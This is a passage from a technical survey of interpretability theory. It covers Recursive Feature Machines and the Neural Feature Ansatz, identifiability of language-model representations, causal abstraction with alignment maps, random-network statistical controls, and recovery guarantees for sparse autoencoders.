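Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed RFMs to imitate a pattern they had seen in neural networks. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, WᵀW measures how strongly the layer weighs each direction of its input. According to their Neural Feature Ansatz, this matrix is proportional to a power of the AGOP, with gradients taken with respect to the layer's input:

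WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ.

An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. The evidence for this one includes a comparison of networks with RFMs on six tasks of recognising attributes in photographs of faces, such as a smile or a necktie. The leading eigenvectors of the networks' first-layer matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with those of the RFMs' matrices. The relation has also been proved in special cases, such as after one gradient step in very wide networks that start near zero.

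Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the ansatz holds with power s = 1/L for linear networks with L layers. Their proof assumes very small training steps and either balanced initial weights or weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. With weight decay, the ansatz holds only in the limit of long training. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit the training data as closely as one likes but violate the ansatz.

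Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a related formula from stationarity alone. Let h(x) be the input to the layer, and let the training loss be the average of the losses ℓᵢ plus (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights. Setting the gradient with respect to W to zero gives

λW = −(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ turns gᵢ into the gradient qᵢ of ℓᵢ with respect to h(xᵢ), by the chain rule. Dividing by λ then gives

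WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ qᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Applying the same step to the output weights gives the representer theorem. The new formula has no exponent to tune, and it holds at any stationary point for any weight matrix that multiplies a layer's activations, provided λ is positive.

In the one-unit network with the penalty 0.1(a² + w²), both runs end with w² = 0.9. After a positive start, only x = 1 contributes to the sum. Its residual is 0.1 and the slope of the output there is 0.9, so the formula gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.2 = 0.9. After a negative start, x = −1 contributes instead and gives the same value. The formula also holds at w = a = 0, where both sides are zero. The formula can therefore show that a network has not reached a stationary point, but it cannot predict which features the network will learn.

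In five-layer networks trained on images of digits and objects, the formula generally matched the final weights better than the ansatz did. But for most of training, the formula's correlation with the weights was low because the weights were not yet stationary.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the AGOP and WᵀW differ almost completely. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all examples are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on x₁ and x₂. But one example in 100,000 comes from a wider range of inputs, and to fit those the network must also compute x₃x₄. Because x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient, the smallest weights that produce both products give x₁ and x₂ only about 7 percent as much weight as x₃ and x₄ in WᵀW. In a trained network, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the new formula and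 below 0.068 for the AGOP.

Both matrices describe this network correctly. The AGOP shows which inputs affect the output on typical data, and WᵀW shows which inputs have the largest first-layer weights. An auditor who relied on the AGOP to find rare behaviour would miss x₃ and x₄.

On ordinary data, the distinction seems to matter less for accuracy. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP in an RFM with their formula and tested both versions on 120 small tabular datasets. Average accuracy was 85.2 percent with their formula and 85.1 percent with the AGOP, compared with 83.7 percent for a kernel that learns no features. On addition modulo 61, both versions reached 100 percent accuracy but learned different feature matrices from the same training data, so high accuracy is not evidence that a machine has found the only suitable features.

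### What a learned metric costs

The exact Shapley credits for product kernels require a kernel with one factor per input. A Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) has this form only if M is diagonal. With two inputs, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between x and z, a nonzero off-diagonal entry m adds the factor exp(−2mΔ₁Δ₂), which does not split into one factor per input.

If M has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and both differences are 1, each input alone gives a factor of e⁻¹, or 0.37. The product of the two factors is 0.14, but the actual kernel value is e⁻³, or 0.05. Because the kernel is not the product of the single-input factors, the fast exact algorithms no longer apply, and with hundreds of inputs only sampling estimates are left.

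Changing coordinates restores the product form. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) writes the learned kernel as an ordinary kernel applied to the transformed inputs √M x and √M z. If that kernel is Gaussian, it is a product with one factor for each transformed coordinate, so the exact algorithms work. But each of these coordinates is a mixture of the original inputs, such as floor area plus half the distance from the centre, and the algorithms assign credit to the mixture rather than to each input in it.

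The choice of mixtures is not unique either, because a Gaussian kernel keeps its product form under any rotation of √M x. If M = I, both differences are 1, and a missing coordinate is treated as having no difference, then each input's exact credit is −0.43 in the original coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the whole difference into one coordinate, and the exact credits become −0.86 for that coordinate and 0 for the other.

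Keeping only the diagonal of M and refitting the predictor would make credits for the original inputs exact again, but the refitted predictor would be a different model. This would not work for the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − z‖_M/L), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues mainly used. The square root in the distance combines all the inputs, so the kernel does not split into one factor per input even when M = I.

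### Reading concepts from a language model

RFMs can also serve as probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from the activations of a trained model. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained one RFM per layer on the activations at the last token of each labelled text. They used the top eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP as the concept's directions and trained a second predictor on the projections from all layers. Unlike a linear probe, an RFM can detect a concept that depends nonlinearly on several directions.

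The table gives their accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks, in percent. The first three concern hallucinated text, and HaluEval-Wild concerns queries likely to cause it. "Linear" is the better of linear and logistic regression.

| Benchmark | RFM, best layer | Linear, best layer | RFM, all layers | Linear, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0 | 78.6 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
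| FAVA | 63.9 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 66.7 |

The differences on the last two benchmarks are smaller than the variation between data splits. On a single layer, the RFM was clearly better on the general HaluEval task and slightly worse on the main one. With all layers combined, the two approaches were nearly equal on both tasks. These results give little reason to think that detecting hallucinations requires a nonlinear probe.

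The AGOP here is computed from the probe's gradients, so its eigenvectors show which directions the probe uses, but the language model may not use them. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore also added the top eigenvector to the activations at every layer as the model generated text, which steered its output towards the chosen concept, such as Shakespearean English. This shows that adding the direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on it in normal use.

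## Whether outputs and interventions determine the internal representation

In the one-unit network, training runs that learned different features also gave different outputs, so the outputs were enough to tell the runs apart. But two networks that agree on every output might still use different features, and an explanation of one would then fail for the other. A representation is identifiable if the outputs determine it up to a stated set of transformations.

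### Equal outputs fix the last layer up to a linear map

Language models and most classifiers compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token or a label, from inner products:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

The embedding f(x) consists of the M activations of the last hidden layer, and the unembedding g(y) consists of the output weights for y. Adding the same vector to every g(y) leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every unnormalized probability by the same factor, which cancels in normalization. We can therefore pick a reference output y₀ and work with the differences g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀).

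Many pairs of f and g give the same probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f with Af and g with A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, leaves the inner product unchanged, because f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y).

The linear identifiability theorem is the converse. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves it and credits it to earlier work by Roeder and others. The theorem assumes that one model meets a diversity condition, which requires that M of the vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent and that M of the differences f(x) − f(x₀) from a reference input x₀ are too. If another model with M dimensions assigns the same probability to every output given any input, then a single invertible matrix A satisfies f(x) = Af′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y) for all x and y.

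Since log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·g₀(y), two models with equal probabilities satisfy f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y). For the M outputs in the diversity condition, these equations combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the vectors g₀(y) and g₀′(y). L has an inverse, so f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), and the matrix A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every input. A is invertible because the embeddings f(x) span all M dimensions. The proof doesn't depend on how training produced the two models, so it applies to learned features too.

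The diversity condition requires more than M possible outputs, where M is the dimension of the representation. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and an embedding dimension of about a thousand. A ten-class image classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer can't meet the condition, because ten outputs give at most nine independent differences.

### What survives a shear

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding is (1, 0) for an informal French text and (0, 1) for a formal English one. The shear A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] turns (u, v) into (u + v, v). The French text stays at (1, 0), but the English text moves to (1, 1), so the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. The similarity between two texts can therefore differ between models with identical outputs.

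A linear probe can detect French equally well in both models, but it needs different weights in each. In the original model, the weights (1, 0) give 1 for the French text and 0 for the English text. In the sheared model, the weights (1, −1) give the same two values, while the old weights would give 1 for both texts and so no longer detect French. In general, a probe w in the original model becomes A⁻ᵀw in the sheared model.

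Steering directions change differently from probe directions. Adding (1, 0) to the original activations makes a text more French without changing its formality. The matching addition in the sheared model is A(1, 0), which is still (1, 0), but a linear probe for French now has the direction (1, −1). Adding the probe's direction instead has the same effect as adding (2, −1) in the original model, which also makes the text less formal. Steering with directions taken from a probe's gradients can have this side effect.

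Equal outputs guarantee that a concept is linearly readable in both models or in neither, but they don't determine a unique direction for it. Identifying one direction requires a further assumption, such as the sparsity that sparse autoencoders rely on. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, while many probes read earlier ones. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

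### Without the diversity condition

If some directions of the embedding never affect the output, models with equal outputs can differ by more than a linear map. Suppose all the vectors g₀(y) lie along the first axis. Then the second coordinate of f(x) does not affect any probability, and replacing it with its square, or with any other function of the input, gives another model with the same outputs. A probe that reads this coordinate in the first model may fail in the second.

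In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to such cases, including models of different widths. They isolate the part of each embedding and unembedding that contributes to the inner products. Two models have the same output probabilities if and only if invertible linear maps connect these effective parts and preserve their inner products. The effective parts therefore have the same number of dimensions in both models, even if one model has 768 units in its last hidden layer and the other has 1,024.

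They then examine which linear properties all equivalent models share. One property concerns a question q appended to a text s, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if

f(s + q) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. Here s + q is the text followed by the question. A linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can then predict the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give after the question.

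Suppose the effective part contains all the directions that matter for the answer and all the directions of f(s) that A_q uses to compute it. Then either every model with the same output probabilities represents the question linearly, or none does. In the simplest case, where f = Bf̃ for an invertible B, the model with representation f̃ satisfies the same kind of equation, with B⁻¹A_qB in place of A_q. The theorem doesn't establish which questions a model represents linearly, or why.

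Researchers have also commonly observed that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel within the effective part exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are a fixed nonzero multiple of the log-odds of the second across all contexts. Equivalent models therefore share this parallelism within the effective part, but outside it the vectors can point in any direction.

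Even so, researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the principal components of whole embeddings and unembeddings. Large distortions outside the effective part would dominate those components and hide the pattern, so the distortions are presumably small in practice. Equal outputs alone would not explain this, but it may happen because the diversity condition holds or because the architecture and training favour certain solutions.

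### Nearly equal outputs can hide different embeddings

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same output probabilities, so the theorem's practical value depends on what happens when those probabilities are close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects their embeddings.

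A version of the construction works in two dimensions with four labels. In the first model, the unembeddings for cat, dog, car and ship have length 10 and point right, up, left and down. Every image has an embedding of length 1 in the direction of its own label. The second model swaps the directions for dog and car, in both the unembeddings and the image embeddings. Each model gives the correct label a probability of 99.99 percent, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But the embeddings of cat and car images point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's.

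The models assign different probabilities to unlikely labels. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability that the second model does. The KL divergence weights this difference by the probability of "dog", which is below 0.0001, so the difference adds little to the divergence. As the unembeddings become longer, the divergence tends to zero while the embeddings do not change. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues with unembeddings of length 18, the divergence was 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 if an invertible linear map connects them, was 0.001.

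The same construction applies to the training loss. If each training input has only one label, both models can come arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy loss, so a low loss does not guarantee that two runs learn similar representations.

Nielsen and colleagues also define the log-likelihood variance distance, and models that are close under this distance do have similar representations. For each label y, they divide its log-probability in each model by the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). They then take the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the two models' scaled log-probabilities. The distance is the largest result of this and similar calculations, including some that exchange the roles of inputs and labels. Two further terms with a small weight compare the standard deviations themselves. The distance gives unlikely labels as much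 weight as likely ones, and in the simulation it stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

If this distance is at most ε, and conditions slightly stronger than diversity hold, then the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is their number of dimensions. The dissimilarity is 0 if the representations match up to a rotation and rescaling of coordinates, after each is linearly transformed in a way determined by its own model's output weights. The dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

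In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Nielsen and colleagues trained image networks with a two-dimensional last layer. In one run, the embeddings of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another, between those of automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation of their embeddings was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. The experiment is therefore evidence only that networks with similar losses can have different representations. The new distance between the networks was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

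Networks trained from different seeds may differ less as they get wider. On a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 and kept those with over 90 percent accuracy. As width increased, the distance between output distributions and the dissimilarity of the representations both fell on average and varied less. No theorem predicts this, and the embeddings again had only two dimensions.

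### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Interventions on a network's activations provide evidence unavailable from its outputs alone. Causal abstraction uses these interventions to test whether the network implements a particular algorithm. For example, suppose a task has four inputs, and the answer is true if (x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄) are both true or both false. One algorithm computes whether x₁ = x₂ (v₁) and whether x₃ = x₄ (v₂), then checks whether v₁ and v₂ agree.

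An interchange intervention runs a computation on a base input but replaces an intermediate value with the one from a source input. Suppose both equalities hold for the base input, but x₁ ≠ x₂ for the source input. Replacing v₁ in the algorithm changes the answer from true to false. In the network, we replace the activations that supposedly hold v₁ with those from the source input. If the network's answer also changes to false, the intervention supports the claim that those activations hold v₁.

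Neurons rarely encode just one variable, so researchers first transform the activations. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to v₁ and others to v₂. The intervention applies φ to the activations from both inputs, copies the coordinates for v₁ from the source to the base, and applies φ⁻¹. The rest of the network then runs on the result. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and co-workers, trains φ by gradient descent so that the network's answers match the algorithm's after such interventions. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of matches on test data.

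### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs or from other such interventions. It has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite texts.
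- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail when the last layer has too few dimensions for the number of outputs, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

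A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two bits is on, and its hidden layer gives a different activation vector for each of the four inputs. We claim that it first computes v, whether both bits are on, and then checks that at least one bit is on and v is false. We let φ map each activation vector to the value of v and a code for the input, as a pair. For the base input (1, 1) and the source input (0, 0), the intervention sets v to false but keeps the code for (1, 1), so the algorithm now outputs yes.

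No input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activations for which the network outputs yes. Repeating this for every combination gives perfect agreement, whether or not the network computes v, because the algorithm's answers are built into the map. The same procedure works for an algorithm that first computes something else, so perfect agreement gives no reason to prefer either algorithm.

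The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, using reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps. For the equality task, they trained a small perceptron with three layers of 16 units. Linear maps gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could be taken as evidence about where the network holds v₁ and v₂. Nonlinear maps gave near perfect accuracy in every layer. With all maps, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for one algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the nonlinear maps.

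They then applied the method to perceptrons with random, untrained weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the best of five runs. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50 percent if they are equally common. The theorem does not cover this result, because an untrained network does not solve the task. The map had learned to select activations for which the random network happened to give the right answers.

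They found the same with Pythia language models on a sentence-completion task. For example, after a text has introduced Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

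These maps do not always work on new data. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, so the maps had partly memorised the names. On the equality task, the maps worked on new inputs, but Sutter and colleagues do not establish why.

### What could justify a linear map

One reply is to restrict φ to linear functions. A linear map can't store an arbitrary table of answers, so the theorem doesn't apply. Sutter and colleagues agree that the restriction avoids the problem, but it needs a justification. If a network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it. If we allow more complex maps, we have no principled way to decide when the map is computing the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

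The usual justification for using linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. The hypothesis is disputed as a general claim. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Such cases don't necessarily rule out linear maps, since a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. But a method that assumes the hypothesis is hard to use as evidence for it.

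The identifiability theorem provides another reason, though only for the last hidden layer. If two models have the same outputs and satisfy the diversity condition, an invertible linear map connects their embeddings. A search over all invertible linear alignment maps can therefore reach the same IIA in both, so its conclusions don't depend on which of the two models is used. The linear maps in these experiments are orthogonal matrices, which preserve right angles, so the argument does not fully cover them. In the sheared model, the directions that add French and formality are 45 degrees apart, and no orthogonal map gives each its own coordinate.

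The best empirical reason to prefer linear maps is that they distinguish trained from untrained networks. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved and came close to 100 percent only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formalize the intuition. They also note that the linear maps' accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

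They recommend deciding case by case whether to restrict the map. A researcher with independent reasons to expect linear encoding can restrict it, while others have to weigh its accuracy against its complexity. Testing the map on names or inputs unlike those in its training data would also help, because a map that has memorised its examples should fail on new ones.

### Random networks as a control

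The random perceptrons and Pythia models serve as a control, since a method that explains them as well as it explains trained models has not detected anything that training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this idea into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

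The paper includes a similar demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5 percent significance level without correction for multiple tests. A trained probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Such a correction would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's accuracy, because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence.

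The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. This requires stating which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. For causal abstraction, the questions are the interchange interventions, the allowed explanations are the algorithms together with their alignment maps, and the error is 1 minus the IIA. A researcher should then report the estimate's uncertainty and compare the estimate with what the same method finds in random networks.

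The test starts with a score, such as probe accuracy or IIA, for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the weights B times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the training of any probe or alignment map. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the tested network is another random draw, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, apart from ties. The probability of p ≤ 0.05 is then at most 5 percent. This guarantee holds for any number of random networks and any interpretability method, and it does not require convex training or fixed features. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

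For the largest Pythia model and the eight-layer map, the trained and random networks both score close to 100 percent. If all 20 random networks match the trained one, p is 21/21 = 1, and the test does not support the explanation. With a linear map, the random networks score lower, so the trained network could pass. In practice, the class of allowed maps should therefore be narrow enough that the method fails on random networks.

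The paper goes too far in claiming that no dead-salmon results can remain when all the weights are randomised. At a 5 percent threshold, up to one random network in 20 still passes the test, and an analysis that searches many layers or concepts needs a further correction.

The way the networks are randomised also affects what the test shows. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything to the score. Keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising only later layers tests whether those layers add anything to what the embeddings contain. Another option is to rotate a layer's activations at random, which takes very little computation. This would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores exactly the same accuracy, but it could be useful for testing a claim about individual neurons.

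More than one explanation can pass the test. Two incompatible algorithms could both fit a trained network better than they fit any random network, and the p-value would give no reason to prefer one. The paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. Researchers may be able to shrink this set by allowing fewer kinds of explanation or by asking more questions, for instance by intervening on more variables. If some explanations answer every question correctly, dropping questions cannot remove any explanation from the set and may add some.

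## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Two networks with equal outputs can have internal representations that differ by a linear map, so the outputs do not determine a single direction for a concept such as French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for individual directions under the added assumption that each activation vector combines only a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, a long list of mostly zeros. Its decoder rebuilds x as Dz, usually plus a constant vector. The columns of D are the feature directions, and training adjusts D and the encoder together so that the rebuilt vector is close to x.

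### A known dictionary can give a unique code

Suppose we already know the dictionary D, and every activation vector is exactly Dz for some code z with at most k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, each vector has only one such code. Two codes z and z′ for the same vector would satisfy D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, it must be zero by linear independence. The argument works even if D has far more columns than rows.

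A large dictionary has too many sets of 2k columns to check one by one. A standard sufficient condition uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. If the columns have length 1, any 2k of them are linearly independent when (2k − 1)μ < 1. For μ = 0.1, this condition holds for ten columns, because 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, but not for twelve, so it guarantees that codes with up to five active features are unique.

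This bound is too weak for the SAEs that researchers train. Any 16,384 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. The coherence bound can therefore guarantee a unique code for at most 14 active features, but SAEs of this size often use 64. Their codes may still be unique, but proving this requires another condition.

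A sparse code can be hard to find even when it is unique. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that finding the best sparse code is NP-hard in general, while a typical SAE encoder is only a linear map followed by a rule such as TopK, which keeps the k largest values. Suppose x = a₁ + 0.05a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are at right angles. A third direction, a₃, has a cosine of 0.1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂. An encoder that scores each feature by its inner product with x gives a₃ a score of 0.1 and a₂ a score of 0.05. With k = 2, it selects a₁ and a₃, although the only correct code uses a₁ and a₂.

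### Learning the dictionary as well

In practice nobody knows D, so training has to find the dictionary and the codes at the same time. Some of the ambiguities this introduces are harmless. Reordering the features, or doubling a column while halving its activations, makes no substantive difference. If activations can be negative, a direction and its opposite are also interchangeable.

Other ambiguities affect the explanation. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, the data cannot separate them. Suppose that "dog" is active only when "animal" is. Then

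animal + dog = 2·animal + (dog − animal),

so a dictionary with the direction "dog − animal" in place of "dog" fits the data equally well, with the same number of active features. As Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) observe in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, both versions of the feature are active on exactly the same inputs. Either would therefore detect dogs, but adding the second direction to the activations would also make them less animal-like.

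The training loss is nonconvex for the same reason as in a two-layer network. Swapping two features gives an equally good solution, but the point halfway between the original and swapped solutions can be much worse. If the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1) and each of two ReLU features fits one of them exactly, the halfway point reconstructs both as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½. Fitting D with fixed codes would be an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex, but learning the encoder at the same time makes the problem nonconvex.

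SAEs trained from different seeds can also learn different features. An SAE with only one feature and a small activation penalty has two equally good minima on the same data, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The seed determines which one it learns, as in the one-unit network. This happens even though the network under study is frozen, because the SAE is a second network that learns its own features.

### What the recovery theorems assume

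Peng and colleagues assume that a true dictionary of M features exists and that every activation vector is exactly a nonnegative combination of at most K of them. They also assume that different codes give clearly different activation vectors, and that the data contain every set of K features, with activations that vary freely within each set. Under these conditions, any well-conditioned dictionary of M features that describes the data exactly with at most K features per input must be the true one, up to order. A smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly needs at least 2K active features on some inputs.

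The requirement that every set of K features occurs is strong because it excludes features that rule each other out, such as "written entirely in French" and "written entirely in English".

A second theorem by Peng and colleagues allows the SAE to be smaller than the true dictionary. If an SAE of size m has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it approximately recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The theorem assumes that each input has exactly K active features and that no feature is present almost every time another is. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed grows as √m, so making the SAE 100 times larger guarantees only ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

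Neither theorem shows that training reaches such a low loss. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a result about training. In their data model, each activation vector is a random sparse mixture of unknown features with nonnegative weights. For instance, the activation vector just before the word "burglary" might mix the features "muddy footprint" and "broken window".

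A neuron with weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b is large enough. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, bias adaptation, replaces the usual sparsity penalty by adjusting each bias to keep the neuron sparsely active but not permanently inactive. A wide SAE is likely to start with at least one neuron fairly well aligned with each true feature. Chen and colleagues prove that, from such a start, the algorithm recovers all the features if the data follow their model and meet further conditions.

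The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm. A variant for language models gives groups of neurons different target frequencies. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it learned more consistent features across runs than TopK did, with a comparable trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B follow the data model.

Without assuming a true dictionary, Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, up to the order and sign of the features. The codes must match too because two runs could learn identical dictionaries and still represent the same input with different features. For example, if a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the activation vector (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two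 directions and √2 times the third. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

They rule this out with a condition on pairs of codes that the SAE actually produces. For two such codes, let S be the set of features active in at least one of them, and let D_S contain the matching columns. For every vector v of activations for these features, the condition requires

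(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖D_S v‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

If S contains two directions with a cosine of 0.1, δ is 0.1. If their cosine is 0.95, δ is 0.95, and two codes can differ by 0.45 while their reconstructions differ by 0.1. When δ is small, therefore, similar reconstructions have similar codes.

The theorem also requires a low reconstruction error and sufficiently varied combinations of features. For any two features, it must be possible to draw two codes that have only the first feature in common, and two codes with nothing in common, one containing the first feature and the other the second. These conditions are much weaker than requiring every set of K features to occur. Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE, for example by allowing negative activations so that one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their versions had lower reconstruction error and were more stable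 between runs.

### Recovering features by querying a function

An SAE learns from the activations that its training texts happen to produce. In *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, Liu (2025) assumes instead that one can choose any input to a function and observe the output. The function must have the form

f(x) = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·x),

where each vᵢ is a feature direction and the response σᵢ can be almost any curve. The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions. Liu requires a minimum angle between any two directions, a limit on how steep the responses are and a small enough error in the observed outputs. His algorithm then finds every direction with a clearly nonlinear response, up to sign, and reconstructs f within a chosen region. The number of queries is polynomial in the relevant quantities.

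The algorithm uses the Fourier transform of f, which breaks f into waves. A function of v·x varies only along v, so all of its waves point along v. For a sum of features, the transform is therefore concentrated near a few lines through the origin. The algorithm searches for these lines by measuring how much of the transform lies in each region it checks and narrowing the search to regions that contain enough of it.

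Linear responses cannot identify directions. The function x₁ + x₂ could come from two features, one for each input, or from a single feature along (1, 1). Quadratic responses cause a similar problem because

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

The limit on steepness excludes this case because the squaring function becomes steeper without bound. The limit therefore matters for identifying the features as well as for approximating the function.

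Liu's result does not involve SAE training or require sparsity, but it restricts f to a sum of separate responses, each to one direction. A deep network applies nonlinear functions to the results of earlier ones, so such a sum may approximate it poorly.

### Which assumptions one can check

For a trained SAE, reconstruction error and the condition of Nelson and colleagues are both easy to measure. To check the condition, one collects pairs of codes and computes the largest and smallest singular values of D_S for each pair, which give the smallest δ that satisfies the condition. The same codes show which features occur together. These checks concern the SAE's own codes, so they do not show whether the network has another set of features that the SAE missed.

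Liu's form can also be tested by comparing the reconstructed function with the model on new inputs. A good fit supports the assumption only in the region tested, and some activation vectors in that region may not correspond to any text.

Researchers cannot directly check whether a true dictionary exists or whether the loss is close to the best possible. They can compare the loss with that of their best run, but every run might have missed a better solution. They can also test predictions. For example, if a true dictionary exists and training finds its common features, those features should appear again when they retrain the SAE from another seed.

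### How many features recur

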